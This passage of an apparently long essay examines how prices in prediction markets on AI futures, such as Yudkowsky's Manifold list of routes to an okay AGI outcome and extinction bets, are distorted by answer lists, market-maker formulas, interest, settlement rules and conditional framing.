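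The Münster traders had no such opportunity, because each group saw only one of the two lists. Traders on a typical list of AI scenarios usually don't have it either. If the list's creator divides "AI progress stalls" into four answers, there is usually no market on "AI progress stalls" as a whole. The combined price of those four answers can then be much too high even though all the prices on the list add up to exactly 100% and nobody can make a sure profit.

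### Equal opening prices have a similar effect

An automated market maker can produce the same pattern even if every trader judges the chances perfectly, because traders may stop before they have moved the equal opening prices all the way to their beliefs. Suppose everyone agrees that a favourite has a 90% chance and the alternative 10%. The creator can list the alternative as one answer or as ten variants, each with a 1% chance. With the same b in both cases, the model of traders with limited risk tolerance from the section on subsidies gives these final prices for an LMSR:

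| Traders' total risk tolerance | Alternative listed as one answer | Total for its ten variants |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times b | 12.2% | 14.8% |
| Equal to b | 25.0% | 51.3% |

When there is little trading, splitting the alternative into several answers makes an event with a 10% chance look more likely than not. Formula-based opening prices can't explain the Münster result, because people there traded with each other. On Manifold, prices could reflect both the opening formula and whatever caused the Münster result, and a reader can't separate the two effects from the final prices.

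### Fifteen routes to an okay outcome

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI much more intelligent than people would probably kill everyone, wrote one of the best-known lists of this kind for Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, where traders bet on what the reason will be. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. An outcome counts as okay if existing people don't die or suffer any other awful fate and the future achieves at least 20% of the value it could have had.

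The list has fifteen lettered routes, A to O, and a catch-all for something wonderful that none of them describes well. Yudkowsky added a seventeenth answer as a joke, in which reality is so impressed by an argument with many categories that it gives them more probability.

The joke is also a warning about partition dependence, which Yudkowsky spells out below the question. Being able to invent fifteen stories about how things go well doesn't make a good outcome likely, and a short answer has no room for the reasons against it. The prices don't show how likely an okay outcome is, because they all assume one. They would add up to 100% even if its chance were one in a thousand. But partition dependence can distort how that 100% is split between the routes.

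The table compares the question's prices at two times with those of a duplicate question. The first column shows prices from some time after July 2025, when 559 people had traded, and the second shows prices by February 2026, when 593 had. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to.

| Reason for an okay outcome | 559 traders | 593 traders | Duplicate, 13 traders |
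|---|---|---|---|
| J. An AI trained on human data and rewarded for kindness just works | 17% | 19% | 4% |
| I. Progress is gradual enough for people to learn safely | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| C. Ordinary alignment work succeeds in the time available | 15% | 9% | 8% |
| M. AI systems successfully do the alignment research | 13% | 9% | 6% |
| K. A new, more alignable kind of AI overtakes today's | 9% | 6% | 20% |
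| A. Worldwide coordination prevents AGI while people enhance themselves | 7% | 3% | 6% |
| B. A huge effort delays AI until alignment is solved | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Catch-all | 8% | 16% | 7% |
| Joke | 3% | at most 1.3% | 1% |

Between the first two columns, the prices of answer I and the catch-all roughly doubled, and the price of C fell by two-fifths. But J, I, C and M all describe alignment proving manageable by fairly ordinary means, and their total barely changed, from 53% to 55%. That stability may be a coincidence, and someone else might group the answers differently, but the total seems to summarize traders' opinion better than any of the four separate prices, since a trader who expects alignment to be easy might reasonably choose any of the four answers.

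The overlap is partly acknowledged in the list, where a note on answer O (early AI makes civilisation saner and better coordinated) states that it isn't exclusive of all the others. In the Manifold comments below the question, one user describes a balance between people with AI and other AIs as a reason for hope. Another replies that this is probably H, a balance of power among many AGIs, and that several options "sort of overlap".

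The comments also help explain some of the low prices. One trader reports buying E, in which an unaligned AI happens to fill the universe with happy life, from 1% up to 8%, but by February 2026 it was back at 1.3%. Another bought more than intended of L, in which civilisation collapses and a wiser one replaces it. L was at about 1% on Manifold in November 2025 and at 1.9% by February. A third trader declined to sell K, explaining that these bets were mainly meant to inform people with influence over research. Such a bet raises the price even if the trader expects to lose money on it.

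### What the duplicates add

Somebody made the duplicate in the last column so that users could bet against answers, which suggests that the original question didn't allow this at the time. Manifold's older pari-mutuel lists had that restriction. Lowering the joke answer from 3% to 1% on one of them required making the whole pot 1.7 times as large, so the old rules could have kept the prices of joke answers too high. Those rules are unlikely to explain the 3% in the first column if traders could already buy NO shares by then, as they could by February 2026.

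The ability to bet against answers probably explains little of the other differences. With 17 answers, the equal opening price is 5.9%, and nine of the duplicate's answers were still within two points of it in December 2025, including five at 6%. Most of these prices reflect the length of the list more than the opinions of the duplicate's 13 traders.

K's price of 20% may not mean much either. Manifold lists the duplicate's liquidity as 1,400 mana. If the duplicate had all of that liquidity from the start, a single bet of about 53 mana would have raised K from 5.9% to 20%.

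In another duplicate, users wrote the answers. By July 2025, 349 people had traded on it, so its prices are harder to explain by a lack of traders. According to Manifold, the three leading answers were "We create a truth economy" at 15%, "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" at 14%, and a long complaint that Yudkowsky's mistakes had failed to cancel out, at 12%. Krantz is the user who held K on the original list, and the first answer links to Krantz's question about a truth economy.

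Yudkowsky's list includes neither of Krantz's themes, so they would have to count under K or the catch-all. On the user-written list, they reached a combined 29%. Partition dependence may have contributed, but a group of users promoting a favourite idea could produce the same result. Either way, the truth economy's 15% on the user-written list is weak evidence that people who think about AI give it a 15% chance of being the reason.

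### Why was Sam Altman dismissed?

After OpenAI dismissed Altman in November 2023, users traded on several markets about the reason. *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* describes how the largest at first let anyone add answers. Users sometimes added an explanation without checking whether it was already there, or added one that differed only slightly from an existing answer, such as "for being manipulative" beside "for being dishonest".

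Later, most of the leading answers were versions of the same explanation, that the board thought Altman had manipulated its members in order to remove one of them, Helen Toner. Although the market had attracted 1.7 million mana, no single price showed how far traders agreed on that explanation.

The creator's promise to count every true answer as correct also encouraged users to write vague ones. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the board acted because of the attempt to remove Toner, and an 80% chance that it thought Altman had misled it about something. The second explanation is true whenever the first is, so it is the safer bet, although it explains less. One user even submitted the board's public statement that Altman had not been consistently candid, and the creator had to disqualify it.

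A second market on the same question used mutually exclusive answers, so a reader could see at once that traders with a strong opinion blamed the attempt to remove a board member and did not think OpenAI had secretly built AGI. *Mantic Monday* prefers this design, and suggests the creator could also split the credit between answers. If the dismissal was 90% about the board member and 10% about AGI, YES shares in those answers would pay 0.9 and 0.1 units.

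Dividing credit avoids an arbitrary choice between two real causes, but it changes what the price means. A price of 10% for AGI could mean a one-in-ten chance that AGI was the whole reason, or near-certainty that it was a tenth of the reason. Several causes will probably have mattered to how AI turned out, so readers of a list of explanations need to know whether credit is divided or goes to a single answer.

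### Adding an answer to a running market

A list about a distant future will probably need new answers. On lists where only one answer can win, Manifold splits each new answer off from "Other" and has to price it before anyone has bet on it. The May 2024 version of *create-answer-cpmm.ts* contains the steps for doing this, though Manifold may have changed them since.

Suppose a three-answer question has a subsidy of 1,000 units, with A at 80% and B and Other at 10% each. The pool for Other holds 1,060.7 YES shares and 117.9 NO shares. A user then pays a 100-unit fee to add an answer.

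1. The program pairs the 117.9 NO shares with as many YES shares and turns the pairs into money. With the fee, it has 217.9 units. It sets aside the 942.8 YES shares left over.
2. It spends 100 units on complete sets for the new answer's pool and 117.9 on complete sets for Other.
3. It puts 942.8 YES shares into both pools. It can copy them because a YES share of the old Other should pay if either the new answer or the new Other wins.
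4. The new answer's pool now has 1,042.8 YES and 100 NO shares, so its price is 100/1,142.8, or 8.75%. Other is back where it was, at 10%, and the four prices total 108.75%.
5. The program buys about 109 NO shares in each answer, which brings the total down to 100%. The purchases leave a gain of about 4.8 units, which it adds to the pools.

| | Before | New answer opens | After rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|
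| A | 80% | 80% | 75.6% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 8.5% |
| New answer | – | 8.75% | 7.4% |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 8.5% |
| Total | 100% | 108.75% | 100% |

Adding the answer raises the combined chance of everything except A and B from 10% to 15.9%, although nobody has expressed a new opinion, so the program itself produces partition dependence. If another user adds a second answer in the same way, A falls to about 71%, and Other and the two answers split from it reach a combined 21%.

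The new answer's opening price depends on the fee and the subsidy, not on how plausible the answer is. With a fee of 25 units instead of 100, it would open at 2.5% before rebalancing. With a fee of 100 and ten times the subsidy, it would open at 1.0%.

The effect is greatest when Other is above 50%, as it often is early on, when few answers are named. The new answer and Other then both open at 50%. Suppose a question with a subsidy of 1,000 has only A at 40% and Other at 60%. After someone adds an answer for 100 units and the program rebalances the prices, A is at 29.7%, the new answer at 26.7% and Other at 43.6%. Even a very implausible answer would get 26.7% until somebody bet against it.

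When someone adds an answer to a list where several answers can win, the program does not change the other prices. The new answer gets its own pool, which opens at 50%.

### What happens to existing shares

Someone who owns 100 YES shares of the old Other keeps them and receives 100 YES shares of the new answer for free. Someone who owns 100 NO shares of the old Other has them exchanged for 100 YES shares of each answer that was already on the list (A and B in the example). The program also cancels standing offers on Other, because the people who made them had a broader category in mind.

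The conversion is fair in the sense that each person gets the same payout as before the list changed, whichever answer wins. But the current value of the shares changes with the prices. The 100 YES shares of Other were worth 10 units, and the two sets that replace them are worth 15.9. The NO shares were worth 90 units, and their replacements are worth 84.1.

A program could avoid this by dividing Other's 10% into 5% and 5% and leaving A and B unchanged. But under an LMSR, halving an answer's price without any trading adds b ln 2 to the sponsor's possible loss on that answer. For three answers and a subsidy of 1,000, b is 910, so the extra risk is 631 units, far more than the 100-unit fee. The sponsor could avoid the extra risk by lowering b, but that would reduce the market's depth.

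A chart of Other's price is hard to read after a new answer is added. If the addition takes Other from 10% to 8.5%, the existing named answers fall too, but the chart makes it look as if traders have become more confident in them. To compare Other's old and new prices, a reader has to add back the price of every answer that came out of it. Even then, the total may include several percentage points that came from the program rather than from traders.

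### Choosing a better list

A fixed list of mutually exclusive answers prevents near-duplicates, price jumps when an answer is added, and rewards for vagueness. *Mantic Monday* recommends such a list for questions about reasons, but warns that if events take an unexpected turn, all the possibilities people still take seriously may end up in Other, making the market useless. This is a serious risk for a question about AI in 2036. If it happens, the creator can open a new market with a new list, but the money in the old one stays tied up.

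Partition dependence can occur even when the answers are mutually exclusive. The Münster lists were exclusive and complete, and the effect on them was large. When Metaculus introduced multiple-choice questions, it expected forecasts to become more accurate because the probabilities would have to add up to 100%. That requirement removes one kind of error, but it doesn't remove partition dependence.

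Nested questions deal with the problem more directly. The creator first asks about a few broad possibilities and then, in separate questions, how each would come about. Suppose a deliberate delay of AI has a 10% chance, there are three other possibilities, and people give a weight w of 10% to equal chances:

| How the list presents a delay | Total price of a delay |
|---|---|
| One of four answers | 11.5% |
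| Three of six answers | 14.0% |
| Six of nine answers | 15.7% |
| One of four, with details in a separate question | 11.5% |

With nesting, the creator can describe six kinds of delay without making a delay look more likely. The price of a delay is pulled towards 25%, however, so the choice of broad categories still affects it.

A yes/no question also pulls forecasts, towards 50%. In *Ragnarök Question Series*, Tamay asks Metaculus forecasters whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI failure. The median of 368 forecasters was 35%. If forecasters' evidence supported 30% and w were 10%, the formula would give 32% for this yes/no question and 29% if AI were one of five listed causes. With w at 45%, as in the weather experiment, the figures would be 39% and 26%. Putting each version to a different group of forecasters could show how much the format matters.

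Each extra question in a nested set needs its own subsidy and traders. Questions about what happens within a branch also need a rule for refunding traders if that branch never occurs. A cheaper check is to add a single market on a group of answers, such as "the reason will be C, I, J or M". Traders could then profit from any gap between the group's price and the sum of its answers' prices, as they could on Intrade. This would work only if both markets used the same settlement rules and someone found the gap worth correcting.

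The catch-all needs to be defined as carefully as the named answers. On Yudkowsky's list, it wins if no other option describes the outcome well, so its price depends partly on how generously traders expect the judge to read the other sixteen. A creator can reduce this uncertainty by giving an example of an outcome that would count as "Other" and by stating whether a combination of two named causes counts as one of them, both or neither. The creator should also state in advance whether new answers can be split off from the catch-all. Yudkowsky warns that its meaning may change if that happens, and a trader who buys it at 8% needs to know whether she is betting on everything missing from today's list or only on whatever is still missing at the end.

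## What a quoted price says about an AI future

People who cite a market in a discussion of AI risk seldom mention its answer list, subsidy or settlement date. They see a price of 2% for an international halt and write that informed people give a halt a 2% chance. That step rests on four premises:

1. Somebody will settle the question, by its own rules and roughly on time.
2. The winnings will be worth having in the future where the site pays them.
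3. Anyone who disagrees with the price can profit by trading.
4. The question's wording matches the claim.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), a thesis on training language models to forecast, also reads a price of X cents as an X% probability and treats prices as the best approximation to true probabilities, which nobody can observe. That may be reasonable for an election, but a model trained on Manifold prices, where nobody can leave an offer below 1%, would learn to give about 1% to events that every trader considers impossible.

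### Settlement

The questions people care about most are often the hardest to settle. *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's column on prediction markets, gives as examples whether AI will be misaligned and whether selling American chips to China will help China win the AI race. Some such questions won't be answered for a long time, some depend on a condition, and some have no agreed test. According to the column, sites probably won't bother with these problems while sports betting pays so well.

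Even a precise question can become impossible to resolve. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people forecast AI developments in 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from AI persuasion from medium to high. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework that April, so the question could not be answered. A list of outcomes for 2036 needs definitions that stay usable for ten years.

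Traders also have to allow for the wait to be paid and for a judge's mistakes, which can account for most of a price of 1% or 2%. On Polymarket, somebody has to propose an outcome, others have two hours to challenge it, and a dispute can go to a vote. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) estimated the return traders require for waiting, using contracts in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week and never reversed sharply. The average was between 3.1% and 6.9% a year, depending on the method of selecting the highest prices, so the 4% in the earlier examples is realistic. The estimate includes compensation for any doubt traders still had about the outcome, so the return required for waiting alone may be lower.

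Near-certain outcomes looked more underpriced the further off settlement was, and correcting for the return traders require removed 48–88% of that trend. Prices of near-certain outcomes also stayed closer to a dollar on lists where traders could convert NO shares, especially long lists, as one would expect if conversion frees most of their money.

### What the winnings will be worth

A dollar isn't worth the same in every future. *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets* (2024) recalls that finance distinguishes real probabilities from market probabilities, which include investors' aversion to risk. Suppose a trader gives an event a chance c, and an extra dollar matters m times as much to her if the event happens as it does otherwise. She breaks even on a small purchase of YES shares at a price of

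cm/(cm + 1 − c).

If a trader gives an AI boom a 10% chance but expects it to make her so rich that a dollar matters half as much to her, she should pay at most 5.3 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the boom happens. She should pay up to 18 cents for the same kind of contract on an equally likely crash in which a dollar would matter twice as much to her.

Some people want to trade to insure themselves against an outcome. According to the March 2026 edition of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, two people from Manifold have announced MNX, an exchange for AI-related contracts, and expect its customers to use it this way. An investor who would suffer from a slowdown in AI may knowingly overpay for shares that pay out if one happens. The more such buyers a market has, the less its price can be read as their estimate of the outcome's probability.

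### Bets on extinction

The extreme case is a future in which money is worthless because nobody is alive. Suppose a YES share in "AI has killed everyone by the end of 2036" costs 5 cents. A trader who gives this a 30% chance still has no reason to hold the share until settlement, since she will never collect if she is right. A NO share pays her in every future where she can spend the money. If traders cared only about the payout, the price would fall towards zero whatever they believed.

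Questions about other events are affected too, if those events make extinction more or less likely. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, works out by how much. A trader who counts only the futures in which she survives to settlement breaks even at the chance of the event given survival, which is

P(E) × (1 − P(X | E)) / (1 − P(X)),

where E is the event and X is extinction before settlement. With a 10% overall chance of extinction, this gives:

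| Event | Trader's belief | Chance of extinction if it happens | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | 5% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Explosion of capabilities | 20% | 40% | 13.3% |
| Extinction itself | 10% | 100% | 0% |

The essay's model has an acknowledged weakness. A trader who expects extinction loses a little by betting at all, because she can't spend the staked money before the end. She could avoid this loss by betting with borrowed money, since the debt never falls due if extinction happens. Some people suggest that she should instead take out a long loan and spend it. That is a real bet on extinction, but the interest rate on such loans also depends on inflation and the lender's trust in the borrower, so nobody can read a probability from it.

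Extinction also has to come before settlement to have this effect. A market on a dangerous decision may pay out weeks before the decision kills anyone, in which case its price needs no correction. For questions that close within a year, the correction is usually tiny. The essay gives the example of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which might delay dangerous AI. The correction raises that market's break-even price from 9 cents to 9.27.

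Over ten years the correction can be large, but the interest traders forgo while waiting pushes the price in the opposite direction. A NO share on extinction bought at 95 cents earns 5.3% over ten years, far less than a bank deposit. The YES price can therefore stay at 5% even if every trader agrees that a YES share will never pay anyone. The price would be the same whether those traders put the chance of extinction at 30% or at 0.01%.

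Other risks besides extinction have the same problem. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, notes that no market can price a risk that would make its own winning shares worthless, such as the exchange's bankruptcy or a law that stops it from paying. By the same reasoning, Polymarket is a poor place to bet on an AI attack that breaks the blockchain Polymarket runs on.

One attempted solution is to have survivors judge the risk in hindsight. Traders on Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* forecast what probability experts in 2100 will think people in 2023 should have given to extinction, or worse, from AI before 2075. One trader objected on the question's page that hindsight bias would be enormous. Another replied that people have estimated the risk of the Cuban Missile Crisis without so much of it. The wait is also a problem, because at 4% interest, a unit paid in 2100 is worth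 about 5.5% of a unit today.

Other questions can never pay a winning trader. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* reports that the leading answer to the Manifold question "If AI kills everyone, how will it do it?" is a gradual monopolization of resources, with an engineered pandemic second. A trader can profit only by selling to other traders later, so the market rewards guessing what those traders will find convincing. Kendiukhov had also just created a question about which organization would be responsible, and warned that its probabilities were meaningless because nobody had traded on it yet.

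### Whether critics can profit

A critic may leave a wrong price alone because the wait is long, the gain is tiny, or there is too little money on the other side. If critics could always profit from correcting wrong prices, events priced at 5% would happen about 5% of the time.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, tested this with 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. For each subject and time to settlement, Le fitted the line

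log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price.

If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so long shots cost too much. For Kalshi trades made more than a month before closing, b was 1.73 in politics, 1.74 in sports, 1.36 in cryptocurrency and 0.96 in entertainment. If we ignore a, which corrects for a general lean towards YES or NO, a price of 5% would mean a chance of about 0.6% in politics and 5.6% in entertainment.

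AI wasn't one of Le's topics, and technology launches on Polymarket went into a large group called "Other". Someone who wants to correct a 5% price on an AI question therefore has no slope measured for AI, and the available slopes differ enough to change the corrected price ninefold. Le also left out prices below 5 cents, and most answers on a long list would be priced in that range.

The amount of trading also matters. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that Kalshi forecast the presidential, state and Senate races more accurately than every model based on polls. Its markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days and attracted little money, did worse. A market on a list of 20 AI scenarios would probably be more like the district markets, except that it would stay open for years.

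### Wording

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) can depend heavily on how the question defines it. Early in 2025, Manifold's traders gave AGI a 47% chance of arriving before 2028, while the median forecast on Metaculus was mid-2030. The two questions defined AGI differently, and one person could consistently hold both forecasts. The Manifold question required a system that could do any intellectual task a person can. The Metaculus question also required skill with robots and particular scores on tests of knowledge and programming.

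At about the same time, the price for OpenAI announcing AGI during 2025 was 27% on Polymarket and 24% on Kalshi, while the price for anyone building it that year was 14% on Manifold. These prices are compatible, since a company can announce AGI and critics can dispute the claim. But a journalist who reported a 27% chance of AGI in 2025 would have given nearly double Manifold's price, which was the more relevant number.

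Similar questions can also be judged by different standards. Before the 2026 American midterms, Astral Codex Ten compared two questions on whether the elections would count as free and fair. A Manifold market with 25 traders implied a 59% chance that observers and the mainstream media would say so. A similar question on Metaculus stood at 92%. Its rules allowed a YES even if observers noted isolated problems, which could explain most of the gap.

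A report of a result can also leave out the question's wording. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts whether a scenario of slow, moderate or rapid progress would best match reality. It then reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios, and agreed to correct the report after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, pointed out the difference. In the standard example, too, an answer wins if it describes 2036 better than the other 19 do, even if it doesn't describe 2036 well.

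### Questions with a condition

A conditional question returns everyone's money if its condition, C, fails. Suppose a trader pays p for a share that pays one unit if both C and A happen. She can gain or lose only if C happens, so she breaks even on average when p equals P(A | C), the chance of A given C. The price does not measure the chance of C itself.

An unlikely condition also weakens the incentive to correct the price. If a share costs 20 cents and a trader thinks it should cost 30, she normally expects a 50% return. If the condition has only a 5% chance of being met, her expected return falls to 2.5%, even though her 20 cents stay in the market just as long.

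Yudkowsky's list of reasons for an okay outcome has such a condition, which readers can easily forget. In an online discussion, one reader grouped the answers by the course of action each implied and added up the prices in each group. The totals were 32% for taking language models very seriously, 20% for carrying on with one's job, 13% for racing to find a better technical approach, 10.4% for ignoring the hype, and 2% for preparing to fight the machines.

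Adding prices is valid when only one answer can win. The reader didn't endorse the totals, and later pointed out that an okay outcome might be very unlikely. If its chance is 10%, the 32% becomes 3.2% of all futures, and the list doesn't cover the other 90%. Inferring strategies from routes is less justified. If AI turns out well because the problem was easy, extra work on it may have made no difference. Work could matter most in futures that would otherwise end badly, but the list leaves out every future that does end badly.

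Futarchy is a proposal to choose policies using conditional markets. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight points out that P(A | C), the chance of A once we learn that C has happened, can differ from the chance of A if we bring C about. Suppose traders think an AI catastrophe is less likely if Congress passes an AI safety bill. The bill might prevent accidents, but its passage might also be a sign that politicians were already being careful in other ways, in which case the low price would partly reflect those other measures. The LessWrong essay on extinction adds that the bill's passage could instead be a sign of danger, if only frightening AI progress would persuade Congress to act.

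Dynomight also shows that prices can rank the options wrongly. In a hypothetical market, traders bet on whether each of two coins will land heads. The organizer will flip whichever coin has the higher price at closing and refund all bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. A trader should pay more for B, because if others discover that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and she will get her money back. Bolton Bailey ran such a market and revealed which way B always lands a day before closing. Before the reveal, traders bid B far above A.

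In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that nobody should base a decision on those early prices. But he replies that the error arises only when information comes out between the pricing and the decision. It goes away if the decision follows at once and people who know what the decision-makers know can trade, or if the decision is random. This is a good answer for a company board that can schedule its vote, but it helps less with a question such as "If governments halt AI development, will there be a catastrophe by 2036?", since years of news will come out between today's pricing and any halt.

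### Questions that settle soon

The four premises hold much better for questions that resolve soon. Early in 2026, the Pentagon declared the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk. Astral Codex Ten reported that Polymarket's price for Anthropic reaching a valuation of $500 billion or more that year fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. The column concluded that the decision had barely harmed the company, and said its author would not have considered this view without the markets.

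With ten months to go and interest at 4%, an outsider has no reason to trade at a price of 83% if she puts the chance between 82.4% and 85.8%. Dollars would still be useful at the end of the year, and company valuations are fairly easy to check. But the question's wording still matters, because a company worth $900 billion could lose a third of its value and still meet the condition. A steady price on the question therefore doesn't prove that nothing happened.

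The column also covered a finer measure, a contract meant to track Anthropic's value at its stock-market debut. The implied value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and returned to $550 billion a day or two later.

Timing is another weakness of market prices. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) compares Polymarket prices with the dates of the first reports of 208 geopolitical events. One day before the reports, prices correctly predicted 56% of these events, compared with all 51 of the central-bank decisions in the study. Only about an eighth of the information in prices was about when an event would happen. An international halt or a serious AI accident is more like a geopolitical event than a scheduled meeting, so a low price for "by next month" offers little reassurance.

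### How accurate forecasts about AI have been

Most measurements of forecast accuracy on AI questions come from Metaculus, where nobody bets. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* (2023) covers 64 settled yes/no questions, on which the site's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207. This score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting YES as 1 and NO as 0, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The forecasts were only a little better than simple baselines.

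Open Philanthropy found an average log score of 0.701 on the numerical questions in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's numerical questions. Higher scores are better, and about 70% of the AI forecasts scored above zero. AI seems to have been harder to forecast than Metaculus's usual subjects, at least up to 2023.

None of this can settle whether a price of 1% should be 0.1%. Suppose all 64 questions had stood at 1%. The chance that none of the events would happen was 53% if that price was right, and 94% if the true chance of each was 0.1%. Even with a true chance of 1%, it takes about 300 independent questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event.

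The survey that Epoch AI describes is more recent, and its forecasters had mixed success:

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
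| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

They did best on some of the benchmarks, where they could extend a visible trend. Three yes/no questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy risks. The median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%. All three happened, so the Brier score was about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three related questions are too few to prove much. The respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress, so their errors may not match those of traders.

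Published predictions by individuals give another comparison. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review by investors, counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among 59 of its predictions from 2018 to 2024. It grades its own predictions and deliberately chooses unusual events, so its 53% hit rate doesn't apply to a list of answers where most must be wrong.

### What changes without a market

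A forecaster on Metaculus who lowers an answer from 1% to 0.1% ties up no money, pays no fees and doesn't need to find a buyer. But the reward for accuracy is still small. On multiple-choice questions, Metaculus scores only the probability that a forecaster gave to the winning option. Under a logarithmic score, moving 0.9 percentage points from a long shot to a favourite at 60% improves the result by only about 0.015 units if the favourite wins, so a busy forecaster may not bother to make the change.

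Extinction is easier to ask about when forecasters don't bet money, because nobody has to collect a payout. In a discussion at Astral Codex Ten, a commenter speaking for Metaculus said the site asks forecasters for their true beliefs on such questions. Forecasters don't lose money by answering honestly, but the site has to rely on their goodwill because being right about extinction wouldn't improve their scores.

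Surveys can also report different groups' forecasts separately. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people with excellent forecasting records gave a median 2.13% chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Specialists in AI risk gave 12%. A market would have combined the forecasts of these two informed groups into one price that depended on which group had more money to bet.

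### Reading one price

Suppose it is December 2026 and the answer "international halt" is priced at 2% in the standard example, which uses an LMSR with a subsidy of 1,000 units and pays no interest on open bets. That answer wins if a halt best describes AI at the end of 2036. It would probably lose if a halt lasted from 2029 to 2032, so its price doesn't estimate the chance that a halt will ever happen.

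The price opened at 5% and could have fallen in two simple ways. A trader may have spent 306 units betting against a halt, for a possible gain of about 10. Or a trader with no opinion about a halt may have spent the same 306 units on a favourite, raising it from 5% to 62% and lowering each of the other 19 answers to 2%. If the other long shots are also at 2%, the second explanation is more likely, and perhaps no trader considered a halt.

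Pushing the price back up to 5% would cost only about 10 units, so a single small bet could undo the fall. The date of the last trade also matters. If governments announced talks on a halt last week and nobody has traded since August, the 2% reflects what traders thought in August.

The range of beliefs that fits the price depends on what it takes to make a trader act:

| Assumption about traders | Chances of a halt that fit a price of 2% |
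|---|---|
| They act on any expected gain, and settlement is days away | 2% |
| They act on any expected gain, but must wait ten years at 4% interest | 0% to 3.0% |
| They act only for an expected gain of 50 units, and settlement is days away | 0% to 13.5% |
| They act only for an expected gain worth 50 units today, and must wait ten years | 0% to 20% |

A trader who thinks a halt has a 5% chance can expect to gain about 1.3 units in today's money by correcting the price, which is hardly worth the time it takes to read the rules. Even if she thought the chance was 20%, her expected gain would be only about 50 units.

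These ranges assume that traders agree. If they disagree and stake everything they have, the average belief behind a price of 2% could be anywhere from 0.04% to 3.96%, even without a long wait. Manski found that such ranges persist when traders learn from the price in plausible ways. The risk of extinction makes a smaller difference here. If traders see a 10% chance of extinction by 2036, but only 1% after a halt, a price of 2% corresponds to a belief of 1.8%.

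Someone citing this market could fairly write that, in December 2026, no trader paying attention seemed to think a halt was likely enough to be worth the trouble of buying.
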